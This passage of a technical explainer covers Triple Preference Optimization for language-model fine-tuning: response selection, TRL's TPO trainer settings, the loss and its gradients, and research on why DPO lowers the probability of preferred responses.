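| 4 | +1.03 | +0.30 | −1.03 | 0.73 | 1.33 |
| 5 | +1.16 | +0.50 | −1.16 | 0.67 | 1.66 |
| 16 | +1.77 | +1.28 | −1.77 | 0.48 | 3.05 |
| 200 | +2.75 | +2.41 | −2.75 | 0.33 | 5.16 |

With four responses per prompt, the rules give these comparisons on average:

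| Rule | Position of the preferred response | Position of the rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | +1.03 | −1.03 | 2.06 |
| Best against a random other (Zephyr) | +1.03 | −0.34 | 1.37 |
| Easy to hard (Curry-DPO) | +1.03 | −1.03, then −0.30, then +0.30 | 2.06, then 1.33, then 0.73 |
| Triple (TPO) | +0.30 | −1.03 | 1.33 |

The Zephyr and TPO rules compare responses that are almost equally far apart on average, but in different parts of the distribution. Zephyr's preferred response is very good for that prompt, and its rejected response is a little below average. TPO's preferred response is only a little above average, and its rejected response is poor.

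As the number of responses grows, the top two scores get closer together. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average gap between the gold and the preferred response is 1.1 points with four responses and 0.5 points with 200. With 200 responses, the half-point check would reject more than half of the prompts, because a few large gaps raise the average and most gaps fall below it. The rule of Saeidi and colleagues therefore suits small ranked sets. A developer with hundreds of responses per prompt would do better to choose a preferred response from further down the ranking.

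The table gives positions on the judge's scale, and the judge's errors exaggerate how far these are from the mean. A response often comes first partly because the judge overrated it. If errors account for half of the variance in the scores for a prompt, the response ranked first of four is on average only 0.73 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, and the one ranked second only 0.21.

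Real scores don't always follow a bell curve. The four scores for the autumn leaves have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.96, which puts the responses at +1.02, +0.51, −0.26 and −1.28, fairly close to the expected positions. Responses E to H are at +0.56, +0.56, +0.37 and −1.49, which are far from those positions. Xiao and colleagues point out that reward scores are often skewed or clustered. In UltraFeedback, the four responses come from four different models, so there is no reason to expect them to behave like four draws from one distribution.

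Xiao and colleagues therefore select responses by their distance from the prompt's mean score instead of by rank. They calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores and take, for example, the response closest to two standard deviations above the mean. This gives more control over the gap, but it needs enough responses to estimate the spread and to find one near each target, and they drew 200 per prompt. With only four or five responses, the method often picks the same ones as a ranking would.

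### The data format in TRL

After selection, each prompt becomes one record with four fields. For the autumn leaves, a record for TRL's TPO trainer could look like this:

```json
{
  "prompt": "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?",
  "reference": " Their green chlorophyll breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments. Some trees also make red ones.",
  "chosen": " Their green chlorophyll breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments.",
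  "rejected": " The leaves go rusty."
}
```

The gold response goes under "reference". Each response begins with a space because it continues the text of the prompt. According to *TPO Trainer*, the library also accepts a conversational version, in which each field holds a list of messages, each with a role (user or assistant) and content. The trainer then adds the formatting the model expects.

The format has no field for scores, so the developer has to apply any minimum score gap before creating the records. The trainer also can't detect when "reference" and "chosen" have been swapped.

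When converting a dataset of best-against-worst pairs into triples, it is easy to make the gold and preferred responses identical by mistake. "Chosen" holds the best response in a pair but the second-best in a triple, so copying the old "chosen" text into "reference" and leaving the rest unchanged puts the same response in both fields. The second-best response is usually missing from the paired dataset, so the developer needs the original list of scored responses to build proper triples. A ready-made set of 40,000 UltraFeedback triples already exists, and the library's example script loads it.

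## The training loss for triples

For each record of a prompt and three responses, TPO computes one number, the loss. Saeidi and colleagues define it as the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}}(\theta) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]}_{\text{preference term}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\Big(-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_g \mid x)\big]\Big)}_{\text{imitation term}}$$

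Here $y_g$ is the gold response, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses, as in DPO. The implicit score is $s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the developer picks the positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The preference term is DPO's loss without the frozen model, and the imitation term is the SFT loss for the gold response.

### From reward to log-probability

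The derivation of the preference term starts, like DPO's, with a model that should earn as much reward as possible. Reward alone is a poor objective, because the model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. DPO prevents this with a penalty for drifting away from the frozen model. Saeidi and colleagues instead borrow a remedy from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. Entropy measures the spread:

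$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

It is zero when one response has all the probability and largest when all responses are equally likely. With $\beta$ as the weight of the bonus, training should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

At the best possible model, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. In symbols, every response satisfies the same condition, with a constant $\lambda$ that depends only on the prompt:

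$$r(x,y) - \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) + 1\big] - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi^*$, and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is DPO's solution without the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Read in the other direction, it expresses the reward as a log-probability plus a constant for the prompt:

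$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Suppose that A, B, C and D were the only possible responses to the question about autumn leaves, and that their scores were the rewards. With $\beta$ at 1, the best model would give them probabilities of 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. The log-probabilities are −0.38, −1.38, −2.88 and −4.88, and the gaps between them equal the gaps between the scores (1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 points). With $\beta$ at 0.5, the probability of A would rise to 0.88, because a smaller bonus rewards variety less.

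The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO. Under the model being trained, the probability that the preferred response beats the rejected one is therefore $\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$, and the preference term is its negative logarithm.

Saeidi and colleagues also show that log-probabilities can stand in for any reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best model. Among rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form $\beta \log \pi$. They prove that a model could represent this reward, but not that training on a few thousand triples finds that model.

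### Consequences of dropping the frozen model

Without a frozen model, the developer needs memory for only one set of parameters. The saving in time is smaller. By a common rule of thumb, computing gradients takes twice as long as reading a response, so a response takes three units of time in the model being trained and one in a frozen model. If all responses have the same length, a triple takes 9 units, a DPO pair 8, and an SFT example followed by a DPO pair 11.

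The starting loss also changes. It is 0.69 for every pair in DPO, but in TPO it depends on how probable the two responses already are, and longer responses are usually less probable. Suppose one response has 300 tokens and another has 500, each with an average log-probability of −1 per token, and $\beta$ is 0.01. The implicit scores are then −3 and −5. If the judge preferred the shorter response, the model already gives the correct order a probability of 0.88 and learns little from the pair. If the judge preferred the longer one, that probability is only 0.12, and the gradient is about seven times as large.

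This could teach a model to write long answers. Saeidi and colleagues checked and found that TPO models wrote shorter answers than most of the competing models. The gold responses in their data were no shorter than the others, so they credit the imitation term.

The entropy bonus also does not keep the model close to fluent text. In the derivation, two strings with equal rewards are equally likely, and there are far more nonsensical strings than sensible ones. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. With $\beta$ at 0.01, a single good 300-token response would need a reward about 35 units higher than gibberish gets to be as likely as all the gibberish of the same length combined. A ten-point scale where one point equals one unit cannot produce a gap that large.

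Training never gets near this theoretical optimum, because it starts from a pre-trained model and takes small steps. The derivation therefore explains the form of the preference term better than it explains why a trained model stays fluent. The starting model, the low learning rate and the imitation term are probably the main reasons it does.

### Adding the imitation term

Saeidi and colleagues add the imitation term, which doesn't follow from the entropy argument, because the preference term alone trains a pessimistic model that learns too little from the preferred responses. As in DPO, the gap between two responses can widen while both become less likely.

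They justify the sum as a Pareto optimal compromise between two objectives. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Any model that globally minimises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, whether $\alpha$ is 0.001 or 1,000. The argument is sound, but it doesn't help in choosing $\alpha$, which has to be set by experiment.

### What the gradient pushes

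The gradient of the whole loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_g \mid x) + \beta\, q\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$$q = \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_l) - s_\theta(y_w)\big)$$

As in DPO, the factor $q$ is the probability of the wrong order under the implicit scores. A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the gold response with weight $\alpha$ and that of the preferred response with weight $\beta q$, and lowers that of the rejected response with weight $\beta q$. As the model learns the right order, $q$ shrinks while $\alpha$ stays the same, so on pairs that the model already orders correctly, the balance shifts towards imitating the gold response.

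No term compares the gold response with the preferred one, so training can leave them clearly in the wrong order. Suppose the log-probabilities are −300 for A, −250 for B and −350 for D. The model gives B a much higher probability than A, which contradicts the judge's ranking. But the preference term compares only B and D, which are in the right order, and it is already down to 0.31. The weight on A is still $\alpha$, the same as if A were the most likely of the three, and training continues to raise the probability of B.

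Whether A gets a stronger push than B depends on the sizes of $\alpha$ and $\beta q$. (If the same text fills both roles, the loss becomes that of Contrastive Preference Optimization, or CPO, an earlier method.)

### How strong each term is

In this example, each of the three responses has 300 tokens, and $\beta$ is 0.01. The gold and preferred responses have log-probabilities of −300, and the rejected response has −350. The implicit scores of the preferred and rejected responses are therefore −3.0 and −3.5. The model gives the right order a probability of $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, so the preference term is 0.47. The push on a response is how much the loss falls for each unit by which the response's log-probability rises. For the preferred response, it is $\beta$ times the probability of the wrong order, which is 0.01 × 0.38, or about 0.0038.

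The push on the gold response depends on whether the code sums or averages the imitation term. Saeidi and colleagues write this term as a full log-probability, summed over the tokens, so the push is $\alpha$. Many SFT programs average over the tokens instead, which divides the push by 300 for a 300-token response.

| Setting | Push on the preferred response | Push on the gold response if summed | Push on the gold response if averaged |
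|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ = 1 (models without instruction tuning) | 0.0038 | 1 | 0.0033 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.05 (instruction-tuned models) | 0.0038 | 0.05 | 0.00017 |

With $\alpha$ at 1, a sum makes the imitation term about 265 times as strong as the preference term, so the method is close to plain SFT on the gold responses. An average makes the two terms nearly equal, and the second-best response gets a slightly stronger push than the best. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the imitation term is still 13 times as strong with a sum, but with an average the preference term is 23 times as strong and the gold response has little effect.

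These ratios are rough, because the same push can change the parameters by different amounts for different texts. The pushes on the preferred and rejected responses also partly cancel if the two share many phrases. The ratio still matters more than the absolute size, because AdamW, the default optimiser in TRL, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 would therefore change little.

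There is reason to suspect that the code averages over tokens. *TPO Trainer* describes the computation as a cross-entropy, which deep-learning libraries usually average over tokens by default. Saeidi and colleagues describe $\alpha$ = 0.05 as weak regularisation for models that have already had extensive SFT, which fits an average better than a term 13 times as strong as the preference term. But neither the documentation nor the formula in the paper is conclusive.

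A developer can tell whether the trainer sums or averages the imitation term from the first logged loss, which is the preference term plus $\alpha$ times the imitation term. With $\alpha$ at 1, the example would give about 300.5 for a sum and 1.5 for an average. If the first value is in the hundreds, the trainer sums, and lowering $\alpha$ to about 0.004 would make the two terms' pushes equal in this example.

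The constant $\beta$ sets both the strength of the preference term and how it is spread over pairs. A large $\beta$ concentrates the term on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, while a small one spreads it almost evenly over all pairs. In the example, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 brings the probability of the correct order close to 1, and the push on the preferred response falls from 0.0038 to 0.0007. If the two log-probabilities were swapped, the same change would raise the push from 0.006 to 0.099.

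### TPO-L and the missing length average

In its derivation, the revised version of the paper defines the entropy with an average over the length of the response, but the objective in the next step contains the full log-probability, not divided by the length. The first version, from 2024, has no length average, and its steps follow from one another.

Keeping the average changes the result. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, the condition for the best model becomes

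$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) + 1\big] + \lambda$$

The constant $\lambda$ still cancels between two responses to one prompt. The added 1 leaves a difference of $\beta/|y_w| - \beta/|y_l|$, which is negligible for responses of a few hundred tokens, so the comparison is between average log-probabilities per token. The length-averaged entropy therefore leads to a loss that divides each log-probability by the response's length, whereas the plain entropy leads to TPO.

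Saeidi and colleagues propose such a loss as a variant called TPO-L. It also has a margin $\gamma$, which SimPO had introduced for pairs. If $a_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,|y|$ is a response's average log-probability per token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO-L}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_g \mid x)\big]$$

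Averaging removes the automatic advantage of short responses. The earlier responses of 300 and 500 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1 per token, now have equal implicit scores. Because of the margin $\gamma$, the term inside the logistic function reaches zero only when the preferred response's average exceeds the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta$. The push to separate them remains strong until then.

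TPO-L needs a larger $\beta$ because averages are much smaller in magnitude than sums. In the example, the averages are −1.00 and −1.17 per token. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the implicit scores differ by less than 0.002, so the preference term barely depends on which response is more likely. With $\beta$ at 10, they differ by 1.7.

### Published settings

Saeidi and colleagues tried learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6 and found that TPO worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 1 and $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. These are the settings they list for their main runs:

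| Run | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma/\beta$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO, Llama 3 and Mistral base models | 1 | 0.01 | none | none | 5e-7 |
| TPO, instruction-tuned models | 0.05 | 0.01 | none | none | 1e-6 |
| TPO-L, Llama 3 base model | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 to 10 | 50 to 1,000 | 5e-7 |
| TPO-L, Mistral base model | 0.05, or 1 with 20,000 triples | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 5e-7 |
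| TPO-L, Llama 3 instruction-tuned | 0.05 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1e-6 |
| TPO-L, Mistral instruction-tuned | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1e-6 |

Batch sizes ranged from 32 triples for the smallest datasets to 256 for the instruction-tuned runs, which used 60,000 prompts. The maximum length was 1,024 tokens for base models and 2,048 for instruction-tuned ones. The learning rate rose during the first tenth of training and then fell along a cosine curve.

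The settings for TPO-L on the Llama 3 base model look wrong. A gap of 0.3 per token is plausible, and would make the preferred response's tokens about 1.3 times as likely on average as the rejected response's. A gap of 50 would make them $e^{50}$ times as likely, which no training run could reach. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the margin could do little except raise the weight on every pair from about 0.5 to almost 1. Yet Saeidi and colleagues report that changing the margin in the run with 40,000 triples had large effects on mathematics and instruction-following scores. The table may contain an error, or the code may scale the loss differently. A developer who wants to try TPO-L on a base model would do better to start from the Mistral settings.

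Even with a sensible $\beta$, the margin is hard to set. Saeidi and colleagues list the effort of finding a good margin as a limitation of the method, and suggest that future work could adjust it automatically for each task. Plain TPO has one fewer constant to tune.

### The TRL trainer

Hugging Face's *Examples* page for TRL 1.12.0 still lists the TPO trainer in the library's experimental part. According to the *TRL* readme, anything there may change or disappear in any release without notice, so a developer who depends on the trainer should pin the library to a specific version.

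The default settings follow the published ones for base models, with $\beta$ at 0.01, $\alpha$ at 1 and a learning rate of 5e-7. For an instruction-tuned model, the published settings translate into this configuration:

```python
from trl.experimental.tpo import TPOConfig

args = TPOConfig(
    output_dir="my-model-tpo",
    loss_type="sigmoid",
    beta=0.01,
    tpo_alpha=0.05,
    learning_rate=1e-6,
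    max_length=2048,
    num_train_epochs=1,
)
```

The last line matters because the default is three passes over the data, but the example command in *TPO Trainer* makes only one. The default learning-rate schedule, a linear decrease without a warm-up, also differs from the paper's. Setting `tpo_alpha` to 0 switches off the imitation term and skips the computation for the gold response, leaving a preference loss on pairs.

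The option `loss_type` changes only the preference term. It has four values:

| `loss_type` | How the preference term works | When the push ends |
|---|---|---|
| `sigmoid` (default) | The original TPO loss, on summed log-probabilities | It fades gradually as the gap widens |
| `hinge` | A penalty that shrinks in a straight line, from the SLiC method | At a gap of $1/\beta$, which is 100 by default |
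| `ipo` | The squared distance from a target gap, on average log-probabilities | At a gap of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 50 by default, and it reverses beyond that |
| `tpo-l` | The TPO-L loss, with the margin `tpo_l_gamma` | It starts to fade around a gap of $\gamma/\beta$, which is 50 by default |

The default $\beta$ suits only losses that use summed log-probabilities. The sums for two 300-token responses commonly differ by 50, but their averages cannot, so anyone who selects `ipo` or `tpo-l` should raise $\beta$. The trainer gives no error or warning if $\beta$ is left at its default.

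The trainer logs the total loss, the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and their implicit rewards, which are the log-probabilities multiplied by $\beta$. It also logs the difference between the two rewards (`rewards/margins`) and the share of triples in which the preferred response has the higher reward (`rewards/accuracies`). In the worked example, the rewards are −3.0 and −3.5, so the margin is 0.5 and the triple counts as correct.

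Developers used to DPO can easily misread these figures. A DPO run starts with a margin of zero, so any positive margin comes from training. In TPO, even at the first step, the margin depends on the lengths of the responses and the probabilities the model assigns to their tokens. An accuracy of 70 per cent may mean only that most preferred responses in the dataset are shorter. The change in these figures since the first step is therefore more informative than their level.

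None of the metrics shows the log-probability of the gold response. Even `mean_token_accuracy`, which measures how often the model's top prediction is the actual next token, is computed on the preferred response. The gold response affects only the total loss, which also includes the preference term. To see whether the model is learning to imitate gold responses, a developer has to compute the log-probability of some held-out ones before and after training.

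## What imitating the best response adds

Saeidi and colleagues added the imitation term because a model trained on pairs alone gave good responses too low a probability. Other researchers have studied the same weakness in DPO, where the preferred and rejected responses often both become less likely during training.

### How both responses become less likely

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records the fall in a small experiment. It applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, using 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons. The average log-probabilities were:

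| Passes over the data | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grew elevenfold, so training went well by DPO's measure, but the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61 units. Normal training makes only a few passes over the data, so this run exaggerates the fall, but several groups have reported that the log-probability of preferred responses also falls in ordinary DPO training.

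The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so any probability the preferred and rejected responses lose in total goes to other responses. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme example. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0.0 and a third response 0.8, the DPO loss is zero and training stops. The SFT loss would reach zero only when the preferred response had a probability of 1.0. In the autumn-leaves example, the third response could be a fluent explanation that no judge scored and that blames air pollution.

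*3D-Properties* (2024) found that preferred responses became more likely early in DPO training and less likely later, while unseen responses became more likely. The effect was mild when the model being trained had generated both responses in a pair.

According to *MaPPO* (2025), Arka Pal and five colleagues showed in *Smaug* (2024), both mathematically and in experiments, that the DPO gradient often lowers the log-probability of the preferred response. They suspected that the cause was pairs whose two responses differ by only a few edits.

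### Why similar responses cause the fall

DPO can't adjust the scores of the preferred and rejected responses separately, raising one and lowering the other, because the scores share parameters. To predict each token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden state. Every token also has its own list, and its score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

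An invented example has three tokens and lists of two numbers, where the first number is larger for words that express a stronger "no". The tokens are No (2, 1), Never (3, 0) and Yes (−2, 1), and the judge prefers No to Never. The direction is therefore (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). With $\beta$ at 1, two steps in that direction have this effect:

| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
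| Hidden state | (1, 3) | (0, 4) | (−1, 5) |
| Probability of No | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Probability of Never | 0.12 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Probability of Yes | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

"Never" is the more strongly negative of the two words, so moving away from it also moves the model away from negation, and the probability of "Yes" rises the most. The loss falls at every step.

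Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, saw this happen in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token responses. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
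| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" in other spellings |

The change in the last row is harmless, because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalization or a space in front. In the other three rows, it moved to the opposite answer.

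For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H(y)$ is the sum of the model's hidden states while it reads the response $y$, then

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H(y_w), H(y_l)\rangle - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and a higher score means more similar responses. To test the score, the researchers used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits between the two responses, which Pal and colleagues had suspected as a cause, did not predict the fall.

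### An experiment with refusals

The fall matters most when the probability moves to harmful text. Razin and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models answer unsafe prompts twice each, then used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After training, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma 2B's dropped from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

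Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better, raising refusal rates further above their starting level. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. An imitation term can therefore make up for badly chosen pairs, though in this experiment choosing better pairs helped more.

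Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved instruction-following in many other projects, so the fall is often harmless. For example, a chat model's answers get no worse when it shifts from one good phrasing to another.

### The pull of the rejected response

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace the problem to the form of the loss. The easiest way to widen the gap that DPO rewards is to make the rejected response less likely. A preferred response with a probability of 0.4 can gain at most 0.92 in log-probability, while the log-probability of a rejected response can fall without limit. The loss is also more sensitive to small changes in the probability of whichever response is less likely. With the preferred response at 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected response, and 40 times as sensitive once the rejected response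 has dropped to 0.01.

This argument is about probabilities, but training changes parameters. The DPO gradient gives the log-probabilities of both responses the same weight, so the imbalance needn't appear in every update. Cho and colleagues did observe it when they used DPO to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1 per cent of a version of UltraFeedback. Both log-probabilities fell, and that of the rejected response fell faster.

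### Four changes to the loss

An imitation term counters the fall because it compares a response with everything else the model could write. In the example with No and Never, the probability is split almost equally between No and Yes after one step. Imitating No at that point would move the hidden state by about (2, 0), which raises the score of No and lowers that of Yes. It would also raise the score of Never, which the preference term is there to hold down. The imitation term pushes harder as the imitated response becomes less likely.

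Most researchers who add an imitation term to DPO use the preferred response as the target. The term's weight is hard to set. In their two-response illustration, Cho and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 or 0.1 left DPO's behaviour largely unchanged, while a weight of 10 drove the model far from the frozen one. In the run with the small Qwen model, a weight of 1 pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards 1.

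*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights for the imitation term between 0.01 and 0.5, and 0.03 scored best on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat instructions. At a weight of 0.5, the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. This implies an unweighted value near 1.4, and therefore an average over tokens rather than a sum. At 0.03, the term's push on the log-probability of a 300-token response would be 0.0001, while DPO's push starts at 0.05 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A term this weak can hardly prevent the response's probability from falling early in training, so the best setting for a chat benchmark may allow such a fall.

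Three other remedies change the preference term itself:

- DPO-Positive (DPOP), from Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the frozen model. The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) - \kappa\max(0, -s_\theta(y_w))\big)$, where $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty.
- Bounded DPO (BDPO), from Cho and colleagues, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture, $\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture never drops below half the original probability, so pushing the rejected response down soon stops paying.
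- Balanced Preference Optimization (BPO), which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, proposed, uses only the weaker of the two changes. The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\min(s_\theta(y_w), -\eta\, s_\theta(y_l))\big)$, where $\eta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the preferred response is lagging, the gradient comes only from that response.

The earlier pair of A and D, with $\beta$ at 0.1, shows the difference. DPO's loss is the same for the two outcomes below, while the other losses separate them:

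| Loss | A up 2, D down 8 | A down 5, D down 15 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DPOP ($\kappa$ = 2) | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| BDPO ($\lambda$ = 0.5) | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| BPO ($\eta$ = 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The joint fall brings DPOP's loss back to its starting value and raises the BDPO and BPO losses above theirs. All three losses need the frozen model as a baseline, so TPO can't use them unmodified. It can use an imitation term, which needs only a response to imitate.

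Cho and colleagues compared these methods on IFEval, a test of 541 instructions that a program can check, and on GSM8K. They fine-tuned every model on the preferred responses first:

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with imitation of the preferred response | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
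| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scores highest on every test, but it beats DPO by at most 2.5 points, and the researchers ran each configuration once. Preventing the joint fall seems to help a little on these tests.

Sun and colleagues report larger gains on mathematics. They drew eight responses per problem and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. Averaged over five benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.9 per cent with BPO and 18.8 with DPO. Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 46.7 with BPO and 41.0 with DPO, a gain of 5.7 points. AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, accounts for 4.7 of those points, because the model solved nine problems with BPO and two with DPO. The abstract's larger figure of 11.7 points is the gain over the base model, which scored 35.0.

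A version of the Qwen model trained with plain SFT scored 44.4 on the same average. BPO scored 46.7 with the hinge loss as its outer function, but 44.5 with DPO's logistic function, practically the same as SFT. For this model, much of BPO's advantage therefore comes from avoiding the damage that DPO did, which imitating good solutions also avoided.

### Fine-tuning before the comparison

Another remedy is to make the preferred responses likely before DPO begins, by fine-tuning on them. The model then starts DPO from a higher level, but the fall itself becomes more likely, according to *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), a follow-up to DPO that shares two of its authors. The argument rests on the average implicit score of responses drawn from the frozen model:

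$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[s_\theta(y)\big] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far two distributions differ. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the average score must fall as soon as the model changes. Suppose the frozen model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes them to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The best response becomes more likely, but the average change in log-probability, weighted by the frozen probabilities, is −0.16.

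Fine-tuning on the preferred responses makes them resemble what the frozen model would write, so their average score should fall too. An experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts fits this. The scores of both the preferred and rejected summaries declined when the model was fine-tuned first, but the preferred summaries' scores stayed above zero when it wasn't. But Razin and colleagues found large falls even in models without this fine-tuning, so it can't be the only cause.

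SFT isn't wasted just because a response's log-probability falls during DPO. If SFT raises it by 40 and DPO then lowers it by 10, it is still 30 higher than before SFT. The SFT learning rate also matters, and *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that a low one produces a better model after DPO.

TPO imitates the gold response instead. In the autumn leaves example, B can still become less likely, but some of the probability it loses should go to A rather than to an unchecked answer. Saeidi and colleagues report that held-out preferred responses were more likely under TPO models trained on more data, and that this trend was weaker for SimPO. They also found that the preferred response became less likely under CPO, even though CPO includes a term for imitating it.

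### Training on swapped labels

Saeidi and colleagues also tested what happens when the comparisons are wrong. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of their 40,000 triples, and then in all of them, leaving the gold responses unchanged. For DPO, they first fine-tuned the model on the same gold responses and then trained it on the altered set of pairs.

The benchmarks included GSM8K and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests on which GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4. When the preferred and rejected answers were swapped in every pair, DPO scored zero on both benchmarks. TPO got worse as the share of swapped pairs grew, but it kept working even when all of them were swapped.

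When half the pairs are swapped at random, the correct and swapped pairs roughly cancel out, leaving DPO little to learn from. When all the pairs are swapped, DPO trains the model to favour the worst response over the second-best. The GSM8K score of zero suggests that this damaged more than the model's reasoning, since a model that still wrote coherent solutions would get some answers right by luck.

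Saeidi and colleagues credit the imitation term for TPO's resilience. That is reasonable, because when every pair is swapped, the imitation term is the only part of the loss that still carries correct information. Both methods used clean gold responses, but DPO trained on them only before the swapped pairs, which could then undo the fine-tuning, while TPO kept imitating them throughout. The amount of protection depends on the weights of the two terms, and these runs used the larger imitation weight.

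The finding comes from clean gold responses, so it may not hold in real pipelines, where the same judge picks all three roles. Suppose the judge overrates response D for its style and gives it 9.0 instead of 4.0. D becomes the gold response, A the preferred one and C the rejected one. The triple passes the half-point check, and the imitation term now trains the model to say that leaves turn colour because of rust. The preference term (A over C) is still correct. Judges that consistently overrate long or confident answers would cause this kind of error across a whole dataset.

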